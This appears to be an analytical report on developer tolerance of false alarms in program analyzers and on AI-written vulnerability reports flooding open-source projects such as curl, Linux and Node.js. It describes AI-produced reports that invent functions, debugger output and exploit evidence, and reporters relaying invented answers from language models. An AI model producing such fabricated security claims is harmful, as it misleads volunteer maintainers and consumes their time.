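Christakis and Bird (2016) report a larger survey at Microsoft in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen developers and received 375 replies. They asked each person for the highest false-positive rate they would tolerate. Ninety percent would accept a rate of 5 percent, 47 percent would accept 15 percent, and only 24 percent would accept 20 percent. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for a rate no higher than 15 to 20 percent, although more than half of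 their respondents would not accept 15 percent.

These limits are very strict. Someone who rejects any tool with more than 20 percent false alarms demands 80 percent precision. If a warning takes 10 minutes to check, and a false one does no further harm, 80 percent is the break-even point only if a real warning saves 12.5 minutes. That may be about right for a badly named variable, but it is far too low for memory corruption. So either most correct warnings are worth very little to the people who receive them, or people are reacting to something other than the average benefit.

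The top complaint in the Microsoft survey was that analyzers come with the wrong checks switched on, such as rules for variable names or spelling in comments. A warning about a misspelled comment may be correct and still waste the developer's time. Bad warning messages came second and false positives third. The developers also cared about how easily they could dismiss a false alarm. Given a choice, 55 percent would rather tolerate false positives that are easy to recognize, and the rest would rather tolerate them in critical code, where missing a bug is worst.

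The survey offers less support for the idea that false alarms make people abandon analyzers. Only 9 percent of respondents, or about 34 people, had used an analyzer and then stopped. Of these, 24 percent stopped because their team no longer required it, 21 percent because they could not find one that suited them, and 18 percent because they had moved to a team or company that did not use one. Christakis and Bird conclude that high false-positive rates lead to disuse, but false positives were not among the three main reasons their respondents gave for stopping. One developer did write that many people ignored their team's analyzer because of false positives. The two findings are compatible, since a team can keep running an analyzer after its developers have stopped reading the results.

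What developers say they will tolerate may also be a poor guide to what they do. When Christakis and Bird asked about problems with analyzers, missed bugs came near the bottom of the list. But when developers had to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed bugs, they split almost evenly, 49.3 to 50.7 percent. Users can't see the bugs a tool misses, which may be why few complained about them until asked directly. Reliability errors caused 65 percent of the 256 serious incidents the researchers examined in Microsoft's online services, yet developers had ranked them ninth among the problems they wanted analyzers to find.

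### Warnings that nobody acts on

Sadowski and colleagues call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer who saw it took no positive action. This definition includes correct warnings that the developer misunderstands and ignores, but excludes mistaken warnings that still lead somebody to improve the code. An example from Google is a check on Java hash tables, which store values under keys. The method "contains" looks for a value, but some programmers call it when they mean to look for a key. A programmer who did mean to look for a value gets a mistaken warning, but can still make the code clearer by calling "containsValue", which does the same thing.

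The definition makes sense for a team whose job is to get bugs fixed. Mozilla's 90 reports of ordinary bugs would mostly pass, because its engineers fixed most of them. But the definition is a bad measure of whether a claim is true, because a real vulnerability that a hurried reader dismisses counts against the tool just as an imaginary one would. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) has the same problem. It labels every warning that developers did not address as non-actionable, whatever the reason, while acknowledging that some may reflect ignorance rather than a decision. A language model trained on these labels to filter warnings would also learn the developers' mistakes.

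Google enforces the idea through Tricorder, a system that displays warnings as comments during code review, when a colleague reads each change before it joins the company's codebase. Reviewers can click "Please fix", and both the reviewer and the author of the change can click "Not useful". If an analyzer's ratio of "Not useful" clicks goes above 10 percent, the Tricorder team disables it until its author has improved it. The team has done this several times, though seldom permanently. It allows no effective false positives in checks that stop a program from compiling. Sadowski admits picking the 10 percent limit somewhat arbitrarily, but says it seems to suit developers.

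In January 2018, Tricorder's users clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and "Not useful" 250 times a day, so "Not useful" made up under 5 percent of the clicks. These counts exclude developers who ignored a warning without clicking, so the true share of effective false positives is probably higher.

One of Google's checks shows how wording alone can make a correct warning look false. The check examined calls to a function that inserts values into a text template. Most such functions accept several kinds of placeholder, but this one accepts only "%s". About once a week, somebody complained that the check was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. In every case the check was right, and the developer had used some other placeholder. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to say explicitly that the function accepts only "%s". Google had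 not changed what the check detected, or when and where developers saw the warning.

This was one message at one company, but poor wording is common. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024) cites an evaluation of 46 analyzers in which more than half gave too little detail in their warnings and more than three quarters offered poor suggestions for a fix. *A Cross-Tool Study on Program Analysis Tool Notification Communication* (Johnson, Pandita and colleagues, 2016) identified 12 kinds of problem that cause developers to misunderstand a tool's messages, and many of these problems affected both novices and experienced developers.

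### When and where the warning appears

Google tried three times to get its developers to use FindBugs, an analyzer for Java programs. From 2006 it ran FindBugs every night on the whole codebase and posted the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few developers visited the dashboard. A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, which led to 1,746 bug reports, but fixed only 640 of the problems, or 16 percent of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct, but the engineers did not think them worth fixing.

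For its third attempt, the team showed the warnings as comments during code review. Google dropped this as well when it replaced its review software in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of effective false positives, and because each developer could customize the warnings, colleagues working on the same code saw different warnings. By 2018, only a few engineers at Google still used FindBugs, running it by hand as a command.

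Facebook's developers fixed far more analyzer warnings when the warnings appeared during code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the team first ran its analyzer, Infer, every night on the company's whole Android codebase. They had worked to bring the false-positive rate below what they believed was 20 percent, and they assigned 20 to 30 issues by hand to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost none of those developers did anything. The team then ran Infer on each change as a developer submitted it for review. The analysis and its false-positive rate were the same as before, but developers fixed more than 70 percent of the issues.

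A warning about old code interrupts whatever developers are doing and makes them recall, or learn, how that code works. If the warning comes during code review, the author already has the code in mind. It is also more likely to reach the right person, since the author of an old bug may have left the company. Defects are also quicker to fix when developers find them early. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), engineers can fix a defect within minutes if they find it while writing the code, within hours if they find it in review, and sometimes only after days if it has reached the live product.

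The comparison holds precision steady, which makes it the best evidence that false alarms are only part of the problem. But several things other than timing also changed. Infer's nightly list covered the whole codebase, including old bugs, while in review it normally showed only problems that the change had just introduced. Google's surveys suggest that this difference matters. Developers judged 74 percent of the issues that stopped their code from compiling to be real problems, compared with 21 percent of those in code they had already checked in. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the gap to testing and review, which have usually caught the worst bugs by the time code is checked in.

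Code review also adds social pressure. Google's reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, whether from a person or a tool, while nobody is waiting for a developer to clear a nightly list. Facebook's figures therefore show the combined effect of warnings that arrive promptly, concern new code, reach its author and are seen by other people. The contribution of each factor can't be separated using these figures. The first trial was also small, but the jump from almost nothing to 70 percent is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 or 30 issues.

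A dashboard can work if reading it is somebody's job. Zoncolan, another of Facebook's analyzers, looks for ways untrusted input could reach sensitive code. Security engineers review all of its alarms on a dashboard. They file a task for the product team for each real flaw, explaining how to fix it, and they explain false alarms to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the tool. Only about a third of its alarm categories also run during code review. There, a security engineer checks most alarms before the code's author has to handle them, and Zoncolan comments directly only in the categories that have proved most reliable. People acted on about 80 percent of its findings, and it accounted for 43.3 percent of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected. The company deliberately tolerates more false positives for security problems than for others.

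Developers who have asked for warnings are also more patient with difficult ones. Facebook's Android engineers wanted to split the app's work across several threads, which risked introducing the kind of concurrency errors that Coverity had stopped reporting, so they asked the Infer team for help. In the year to March 2018, developers made more than 2,500 fixes in response to reports from the resulting tool. They fixed only about half of what it reported, compared with 70 percent for Infer's earlier checks, but said they appreciated the reports because such errors are hard to debug.

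### How much is due to false alarms?

None of these comparisons varies only the false-positive rate. The third FindBugs attempt comes closest to isolating the effect of false positives, because the warnings appeared in code review and Google's developers still lost confidence in them. But customization also caused problems, and "effective" false positives include correct warnings that people ignored.

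Counts of complaints suggest a larger role for false alarms than the interviews and the Microsoft survey do. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers about security analyzers. More than two thirds mentioned false positives as a recurring problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. These counts measure how often researchers mention a problem, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does. For example, a paper that proposes a way to reduce false positives will naturally mention developers' dislike of them to justify the work.

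Most analyzers let developers suppress a warning by adding a note to the code or a line to a configuration file. *Quieting the Static* (2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, and found that false positives accounted for only a minor share of suppressions. A significant number hid genuine weaknesses that developers had left for later, and others came from misleading suggestions or mistaken assumptions. But only developers who still use an analyzer suppress its warnings, so the study could not capture those who had already quit because of false alarms.

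Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, warn that some suppressions serve no purpose and that developers can suppress warnings unintentionally. For example, a note that silences one harmless warning may also silence a serious one that later appears in the same place. This resembles the problem with Coverity's stored verdicts, except that here nobody looked at the hidden warning. Hu and colleagues recommend clearer messages and a separate category for warnings about third-party code.

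Recent work suggests that the old complaints persist. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) studies tools that check smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. These programs often control money, so developers have strong reasons to take warnings seriously. Yet the paper finds that false alarms, missed bugs, unclear explanations and poor integration erode developers' trust, often until they tire of warnings and dismiss critical ones. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) also describes false alarms as a key reason why developers distrust or avoid analyzers. It traces particular false alarms from CodeQL, a widely used analyzer, to their causes in the code and in what the program trusts, to see whether better rules could prevent them.

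Developers at Tencent continue to read their code analyzer's alarms even though many are false. In the sample that Du and colleagues collected there, 76 percent of the alarms were false, two and a half times the rate at which Coverity's customers began to ignore that tool. Tencent's analyzer scans every change before it can enter the codebase, and developers have to review every alarm. Christakis and Bird likewise found that team policy often determines whether people use an analyzer. Requiring developers to open each alarm is still easier than getting them to think about it.

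### Readers outside the large companies

The most detailed field evidence comes from Google and Facebook, two very large firms that build their own analyzers and pay teams to improve them. If a check annoys people, those teams can reword its message, limit it to certain projects or turn it off. A smaller organization can copy some of this. Wadhams arranged for an analyzer's results to appear automatically in the software one organization already used to track its work, and the developers said this made them more willing to use the tool. But this was a single workplace, and the developers' opinions may change once the arrangement is no longer new.

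An open-source maintainer is in a much worse position to check a stranger's security report than a developer is to check a warning in code review. The developer wrote the code recently and needs to finish the change anyway. The maintainer has to interrupt other work, perhaps to look at a function that somebody else wrote ten years ago. This is close to the situation of the Facebook developers who ignored a nightly list of warnings, even though its creators believed that more than 80 percent of the warnings were right. But a maintainer has more to lose by ignoring a vulnerability than a developer has by ignoring a possible crash, and Facebook's security engineers were willing to sort through more false alarms for that reason. The tolerance figures from Microsoft therefore don't show what rate of false reports would make a maintainer stop reading, although some maintainers already leave AI-discovered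 reports unanswered.

AI tools also change the warnings themselves. A language model can explain a suspected bug at length in plain English, which should help with the obscure messages that Johnson and colleagues often heard about. But when a warning is wrong, a fluent, detailed explanation makes the error harder to spot, and over half of Microsoft's developers preferred false positives that are easy to recognize.

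AI scanners may also give less consistent results. Coverity's customers wanted the same results from one run to the next, even after they had changed their code or upgraded the tool. The company tried to keep the change in results below 5 percent with each release and banned randomness from its analysis. Microsoft's developers said that if a tool gives different results each time, they can't easily tell whether they have fixed a problem. Contrast Security's AI scanner, whose results differed widely between runs, would have satisfied neither group. A maintainer who gets a report from such a scanner, then runs the same tool and doesn't see the flaw, learns very little about whether the flaw is real.

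## What AI-written reports have cost open-source maintainers

The curl project has documented the effect of easily produced reports more openly than most projects. It publishes most of the reports it receives, including the bad ones, once it has dealt with them. It began paying for vulnerabilities in April 2019. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By January 2024, it had received 415 reports, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The team confirmed 64 of them (15 percent) as security problems, and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The remaining two thirds were neither, but they took little time because most were as easy to recognize as spam.

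By July 2025, only about 5 percent of the reports curl had received that year had turned out to be vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. With one vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it found, compared with 10 to 80 hours at the old rate of 15 percent. The hours are a rough guess, but the confirmation rate comes from the project's records. Some team members may have only three hours a week for curl, and one bad report can use up all of that time.

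Obvious machine-written junk, which maintainers call "AI slop", explains only a small part of the fall. Stenberg put it at about 20 percent of the reports. Excluding it would raise the share of reports that identified vulnerabilities from 5 percent to just over 6. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better. He also wonders whether people had already found the easiest flaws in the first five years of bounties.

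In January 2026 curl received twenty reports in 21 days, seven of them within 16 hours, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. Peters (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying of the seven that "none of them identified a vulnerability." At the end of the month curl stopped paying for reports. In nearly seven years the bounty had helped find 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000. The project also left HackerOne, the platform where it had collected reports, but returned in March without offering rewards.

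By April 2026 the junk had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15 to 16 percent, with reports arriving about twice as often as in 2025. The main reason for the improvement was probably better AI models rather than the end of curl's bounty, though ending it may have driven away some of the worst reporters. A few days after it ended, Stenberg said early data suggested that the change might make little difference. At his talk that month, somebody from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600 percent increase in bad reports. The Linux kernel's security list, which curl's bounty didn't affect, also went from mostly slop to mostly correct reports in early 2026.

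### A report in which everything was false

One of Stenberg's favorite examples of slop is *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, a report submitted on May 4, 2025, by a HackerOne user called evilginx. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, carries several streams of data over one connection. The report claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other, and that this loop would corrupt curl's memory. It rated the risk as high and said that an attacker could trigger the flaw remotely without logging in, which is the kind of claim that makes maintainers put their other work aside.

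To see the crash, a reader first had to set up the malicious server. The report included a patch for aioquic, a Python library that can act as an HTTP/3 server. The patch is labeled as having nine new lines but contains only five, and its supposed version identifiers are 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, so it would probably fail to apply. But a failed patch proves little, because people make mistakes when they copy text into a form. A conscientious maintainer might well try to repair it.

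The next part was the attack program, which fills many streams with the letter A, supposedly to arrange curl's memory in a way that helps the attack. It then sends the loop, followed by the text "TRIGGER_MEMORY_CORRUPTION". According to a comment, the program opens 100 streams, but the code opens 50. A reader who ran it and saw no crash would still have to study how curl handles stream priorities to decide whether a different arrangement of memory might work.

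The report also included output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. The output placed the crash in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, which doesn't exist in curl. But curl can use a real library called ngtcp2 for HTTP/3, so a reader who couldn't find the function in curl's own code would have to search that library too.

The most alarming detail was the value in one processor register, 0x4141414141414141, which is the letter A repeated eight times. Security engineers recognize this pattern as a sign that an attacker's data has reached somewhere it should never be. It also matches the letters that the attack program sends, so comparing the parts of the report with each other would have made it look more credible. But the crash never happened, and Stenberg lists the debugger session and the register contents among the lies in the report.

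A search for the function's name could have exposed the report within minutes. The team closed it the same day, but Stenberg told his audience that he "wasted far too much time" on it. He says he was still a little inexperienced with such reports. Some warning signs are easier to see in hindsight. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", and no name follows "Prepared by".

In December 2023, a report claimed a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, another web protocol. The code existed, so searching for a missing function wouldn't have exposed the false claim. Within 19 minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the problem, so he asked the reporter where it was. He asked more questions, got more invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. Asking for more evidence saves no work if the reporter pastes the question into a language model,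 because every reply gives the maintainer another claim to check.

### Why better reports made more work

For every 100 reports that curl received in 2025, it received about 200 in the same length of time in spring 2026. Fewer than five of the 100 described vulnerabilities, compared with about 32 of the 200. Although the confirmation rate had tripled, the number of reports that did not describe a vulnerability rose from about 95 to about 168. Many of these described ordinary bugs. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the average share of such reports in 2026 as about 43 percent, or 86 of the 200. The remaining 82 or so described no real problem, and that is perhaps as many as the team had been rejecting before. The team now also had well over a hundred real problems to deal with.

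A confirmed vulnerability takes much more work than a rejected report. Someone has to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, explain it in a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as its bug bounty had produced in its history.

Deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability usually takes the longest. Stenberg's estimate of hours to days applies to this assessment, and he says the fix is usually quick. A good report takes longer to assess because it passes the quick checks, so maintainers must then work out whether an attacker could reach the flaw and whether it falls within the project's threat model. The answer is often unclear even to experts. In the *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for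 the next release, then deciding it was just a bug. A week earlier, he had counted seven new reports, only one of which was a vulnerability. Others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

Maintainers still carry much of the burden when the evidence is good, as a batch of reports curl received in November shows. The project had joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. The first email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a report and reproducer, and many with a suggested patch. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

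Ordinary bugs made up 80 percent of the batch, the same share as in the reports that Anthropic had sent to Mozilla. Mozilla had been happy to fix most of its bugs, but Stenberg was less enthusiastic. The reports described mostly theoretical problems that no user had ever run into, and were far too long even when the problem was simple. A few patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes still needed human work. Eleven bugs were still open when he wrote about them, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if future findings were equally trivial. The count of five confirmed vulnerabilities was low partly because the project had begun to reject unlikely problems that it would once have rated as low severity.

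Models are good at finding problems that are unlikely to arise in practice. libcurl, curl's core library, has hundreds of options, and according to Stenberg many new reports describe combinations of them that nobody is likely to use. He would like to dismiss more of these reports, but a reporter who disagrees can appeal to MITRE, the organization that settles disputes over CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. One reporter appealed over a bug involving web addresses that begin with a dot, which the normal address lookup system doesn't allow. curl had fixed the bug in December 2025 and decided that it didn't deserve a CVE. MITRE asked the project to explain this decision three times, in February, May and June 2026, before agreeing with it. Stenberg does not say whether the reporter used AI, but any rejected finding could lead to a similar exchange.

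Duplicate reports also add to maintainers' work. Stenberg says it is now easy to get very detailed duplicates, which he takes as a sign that the reporters used AI. A maintainer may have to understand two long reports before realizing that they describe the same flaw.

In May, Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his hours. curl then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg said that the maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to reviewing features and improving documentation, which security reports had displaced. The pause applied only to curl, and reports kept arriving at other projects whose security teams he belongs to.

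In late October the curl project began handling minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, hoping outsiders would help assess them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The load of reports has therefore affected users' security as well as maintainers' time, although the project limits the risk by keeping the most serious flaws private.

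### What other projects have counted

curl was unusual at first. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties and found that, in the year before curl's bounty ended, the number of reports to projects such as Ruby, Rails and Node.js had stayed about the same or fallen slightly. The flood had become much more widespread by April 2026, when people from more than two dozen other projects, Ruby among them, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same rise in good AI-assisted reports. He calls his poll unscientific, and people who hadn't noticed any change had little reason to answer it.

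The Linux kernel's security list has had one of the clearest increases in reports. Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on the list, said it had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then probably ten a week over the following year, with the increase all slop (quoted in Willison, 2026). Since the beginning of 2026, it had received five to ten a day. These figures are from memory, but even if reports came only on working days, the rate had grown at least eightfold. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

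Tarreau also said that duplicate reports, which had never happened before, now came every day. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and lead developer, described the list as "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes his complaint that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that somebody had fixed the problem weeks ago, though he gave no count of the duplicates. The kernel's documentation says that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. Because the list is private, they can't see each other's reports.

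Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, had seemed to avoid the surge of AI-written reports, but no longer does. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week to triage, almost all of them written by AI. Usually the maintainer has to explain that a report falls outside the software's threat model. The maintainer argues about each report with an AI agent, challenging the agent repeatedly until it either writes a long rebuttal or, more rarely, shows that the vulnerability is real.

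In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), estimated that each report takes two to eight hours. At that rate, the Node.js maintainer's reports would take 40 to 320 hours a week, so most must take far less. His estimate is more believable for a report that is not dismissed at first look, or for a small project whose maintainer has no practiced routine. Robinson also estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some projects now get hundreds at once. A hundred reports at two hours each would take five weeks of full-time work.

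The Node.js maintainer has become much harder to convince after wrongly accepting some reports, and pays more attention after realizing that a human is on the other side. This caution saves time, but it risks the same cycle of distrust and wrong dismissals as with code analyzers. A correct report from someone who communicates only through an AI is now less likely to be accepted than it should be.

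*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers about AI-assisted work, run by the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. Respondents' estimates, which were not based on counts, imply that about one in four submitted code changes is low quality or AI-generated. The estimate is close to one in three for projects with more than 50 contributors. Some of these changes may be useful, since the category includes AI-generated work of any quality. The survey also covered proposed code changes, which limits its relevance to security reports. Stenberg says that curl's flood has been only of vulnerability reports, with nothing similar among its proposed changes.

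The survey is better evidence about how maintainers feel and what they do. Maintainers of large projects now name burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, ahead of code quality. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help vet contributions, and about a quarter have no check for AI-assisted code. Six in ten developers say they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admit to sending it unchecked. These answers are hard to reconcile with the maintainers' estimates, unless careless contributors send far more changes than others or were less likely to answer honestly.

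### What maintainers would lose by ignoring them

Willison (2025) quotes Stenberg as saying in May 2025 that curl had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". As far as its maintainers knew, discarding every AI-assisted report at that time would not have made them miss a valid one. Sixteen months later, the same rule could have left curl's users exposed to one of the project's worst flaws in years.

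On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a flaw that OSS Scanner had found in how curl uploads data over HTTP/2. Curl sometimes kept using memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run its own code on the user's machine. The curl team rated the flaw as high severity rather than critical because several unlikely conditions had to hold and a crash was the most likely result. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and released the fix two weeks earlier than planned.

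Stenberg calls the report and its reproducer "awesome", and the quick confirmation suggests that the most serious reports don't necessarily take the longest to check. But a maintainer can't tell from the title which report deserves hours of checking. Submitters to curl's bounty described almost every report as critical.

Other projects have also benefited from AI-assisted searches. The security company Aisle used its AI agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, found about two dozen real bugs with an AI-assisted fuzzer. In a separate experiment, he produced 60 patches, about two thirds of which were correct after some cleanup. He did his own checking, however, so the kernel's other maintainers received fixes instead of unchecked claims.

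Ignoring reports has also become riskier because attackers can use the same tools. When two honest researchers report the same flaw on the same day, the duplicate wastes maintainers' time, but it also suggests that the flaw is easy to find and that an attacker could probably find it too. If the project leaves the first report unread for a month, an attacker may learn of the flaw before the maintainers do. curl's July pause caused no known harm, but when it ended, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to be sure.

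Slow replies can drive away the people who send the best reports. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, says organizations now take far longer to review genuine findings. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Shah doubts it is worth continuing to send original research to programs that can't tell an established researcher from someone with no credibility. If enough people like Shah stop reporting, a larger share of the remaining reports will be bad, and maintainers will have more reason to ignore them.

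## Which reports hold up: a study of 120,918 bug reports

A maintainer who can't fully check every report has to guess which ones deserve the time. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) asked experienced developers at three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, which items in bug reports they had used when fixing bugs of any kind. Each developer then picked up to three that had helped most. Of those who had used steps to reproduce a failure, 83 percent put them in their top three. The figure was 57 percent for stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it failed, and 51 percent for test cases, while almost nobody picked the severity rating.

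Bug reporters' ranking of what developers need closely matched the developers' own (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But what they supplied had almost no correlation with what developers found most helpful (−0.04), probably because the most useful items were hard to produce. Three quarters of the reporters who had supplied a test case counted it among the most difficult items. The developers' worst problems were missing information and errors in the steps to reproduce a bug, and few complained much about duplicates.

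Only 130 developers gave usable answers, and each had volunteered five minutes of their time. Still, the survey is a useful baseline from before AI, when a detailed report usually meant somebody had worked on it.

### Finding the AI reports

In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They started with the most popular projects in eight programming languages, kept those with 500 to 4,000 issues in that period, picked 100 at random and added the Linux kernel. The reports come from public trackers and describe bugs of all kinds. Most vulnerability reports are probably missing, since projects usually ask people to send those privately.

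A language model, GLM 5.3, read each report and the discussion below it, and labeled AI's role. It found 3,000 reports with some AI involvement. Liu and colleagues call 2,508 of these AI-assisted, meaning that a person ran into a problem and used AI to diagnose, reproduce or describe it. Another 396 were AI-discovered, meaning that AI found the suspected bug, usually by reading source code. In the remaining 96, maintainers suspected AI involvement but nobody confirmed it. AI-involved reports rose from 0.7 percent of all reports in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. AI-discovered reports grew fastest, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

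These counts depend on people admitting that they used AI, and many don't. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 proposed code changes that maintainers had marked as slop. Only 14 percent of the contributors had disclosed using AI at the start, and fewer than 2 percent did so after a maintainer asked. If bug reporters were equally secretive, more than half of all reports would have involved AI by the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably lower, because people who send slop have more reason than most to hide their use of AI.

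According to Hora (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, about half of the AI policies in popular open-source projects require disclosure of AI use, and fewer than a third give any guidance on issues, bugs and security. Requesting disclosure may not achieve much. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers eight scientific Python projects that all request it. In the median project, fewer than 5 percent of the year's proposed changes included a disclosure.

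Liu and colleagues' comparison group therefore contains an unknown number of reports written with AI, which tends to hide any difference between the groups. People who disclose using AI may also be more careful than those who conceal it, in which case the AI-involved reports in the study are better than AI-written reports in general.

### More complete, but no more often right

The model measured completeness by checking each report for seven elements, including the affected component, the conditions that trigger the failure, and steps to reproduce it. It rated 51 percent of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 34 percent of the others. The AI-involved reports were also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters compared with 1,636.

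The study counted a report as valid if maintainers' replies confirmed the bug, invalid if they rejected it, and uncertain if they did neither. Among reports with a clear verdict, 61 percent of those involving AI were valid, compared with 51 percent of the rest.

That ten-point lead disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared reports to the same project in the same quarter. To see how this can happen, suppose one project confirms 80 percent of the reports it decides and another confirms 40 percent, no matter who wrote them. If 75 percent of the AI-involved reports go to the first project and 75 percent of the others go to the second, 70 percent of the AI-involved reports will be valid and only 50 percent of the others. In the real data, almost half of the AI-involved reports went to projects written in Python, twice the share among all reports. After the adjustment, AI-involved reports were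 0.37 percentage points less likely to be valid, which is no real difference.

The lead in completeness shrank too, but 9 points of it remained. The study's figures can't establish that AI makes reports look better without making them more accurate, although Liu and colleagues suggest something close to this. Across all reports, highly complete ones were valid more often. Even if that relationship held fully for AI-involved reports, their remaining lead in completeness would correspond to being valid only about 2 points more often. The study could easily miss an advantage that small, because its margin of error for the validity of AI-assisted reports runs from 3 points below other reports to 5 points above.

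Two of the study's examples show that polish is a poor guide to whether a report is correct. In a report to Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, the reporter listed ten security findings and said that a review by several AI agents had already removed 23 percent as false positives. One finding assumed that an attacker could control a certain web address, but a project member replied that the address was fixed in the code. In the other example, someone told the OpenSSL project that a check for missing encryption keys worked backwards. The reporter admitted not being an expert on the processor involved, explained how the code's behavior differed from its comment, and mentioned that Claude had found the problem. The maintainer confirmed the bug and promised a fix with tests.

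Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the share that was valid rose by about 5 percentage points per quarter during the study. But the share of AI-involved reports without a verdict grew from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. Missing verdicts matter most for AI-discovered reports. Maintainers confirmed 101 of the 396, rejected 48, and gave no clear verdict on the other 247, or 62 percent. Two thirds of the decided reports were valid, but the valid share of all 396 could be anywhere from 26 percent, if every undecided report was invalid, to 88 percent, if every one was valid.

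### Which kinds of help went with valid reports

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the validity of reports varied with what people had used AI for, and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a report with a 50 percent chance of being valid has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 2.25 raises those odds to 2.25, which is a probability of 69 percent, so the report is 1.4 times as likely to be valid, not 2.25 times. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that odds ratios always look larger than the change in probability, and that the gap widens as the outcome becomes more common.

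The last column of this table applies each odds ratio to a report that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance.

| AI helped with | Valid, among decided reports | Odds ratio | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 81% | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 69% |
| Diagnosis | 66% | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 59% |
| Suggesting a fix | 65% | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 58% |
| Writing the report | 64% | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 51% |
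| Finding information | 57% | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 48% |
| Debugging support | 51% | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 | 40% |

After a correction for running many tests at once, only reproduction and diagnosis had a statistically significant link to validity. Liu and colleagues conclude that AI is more useful for reproducing and investigating failures than for writing descriptions or fixes.

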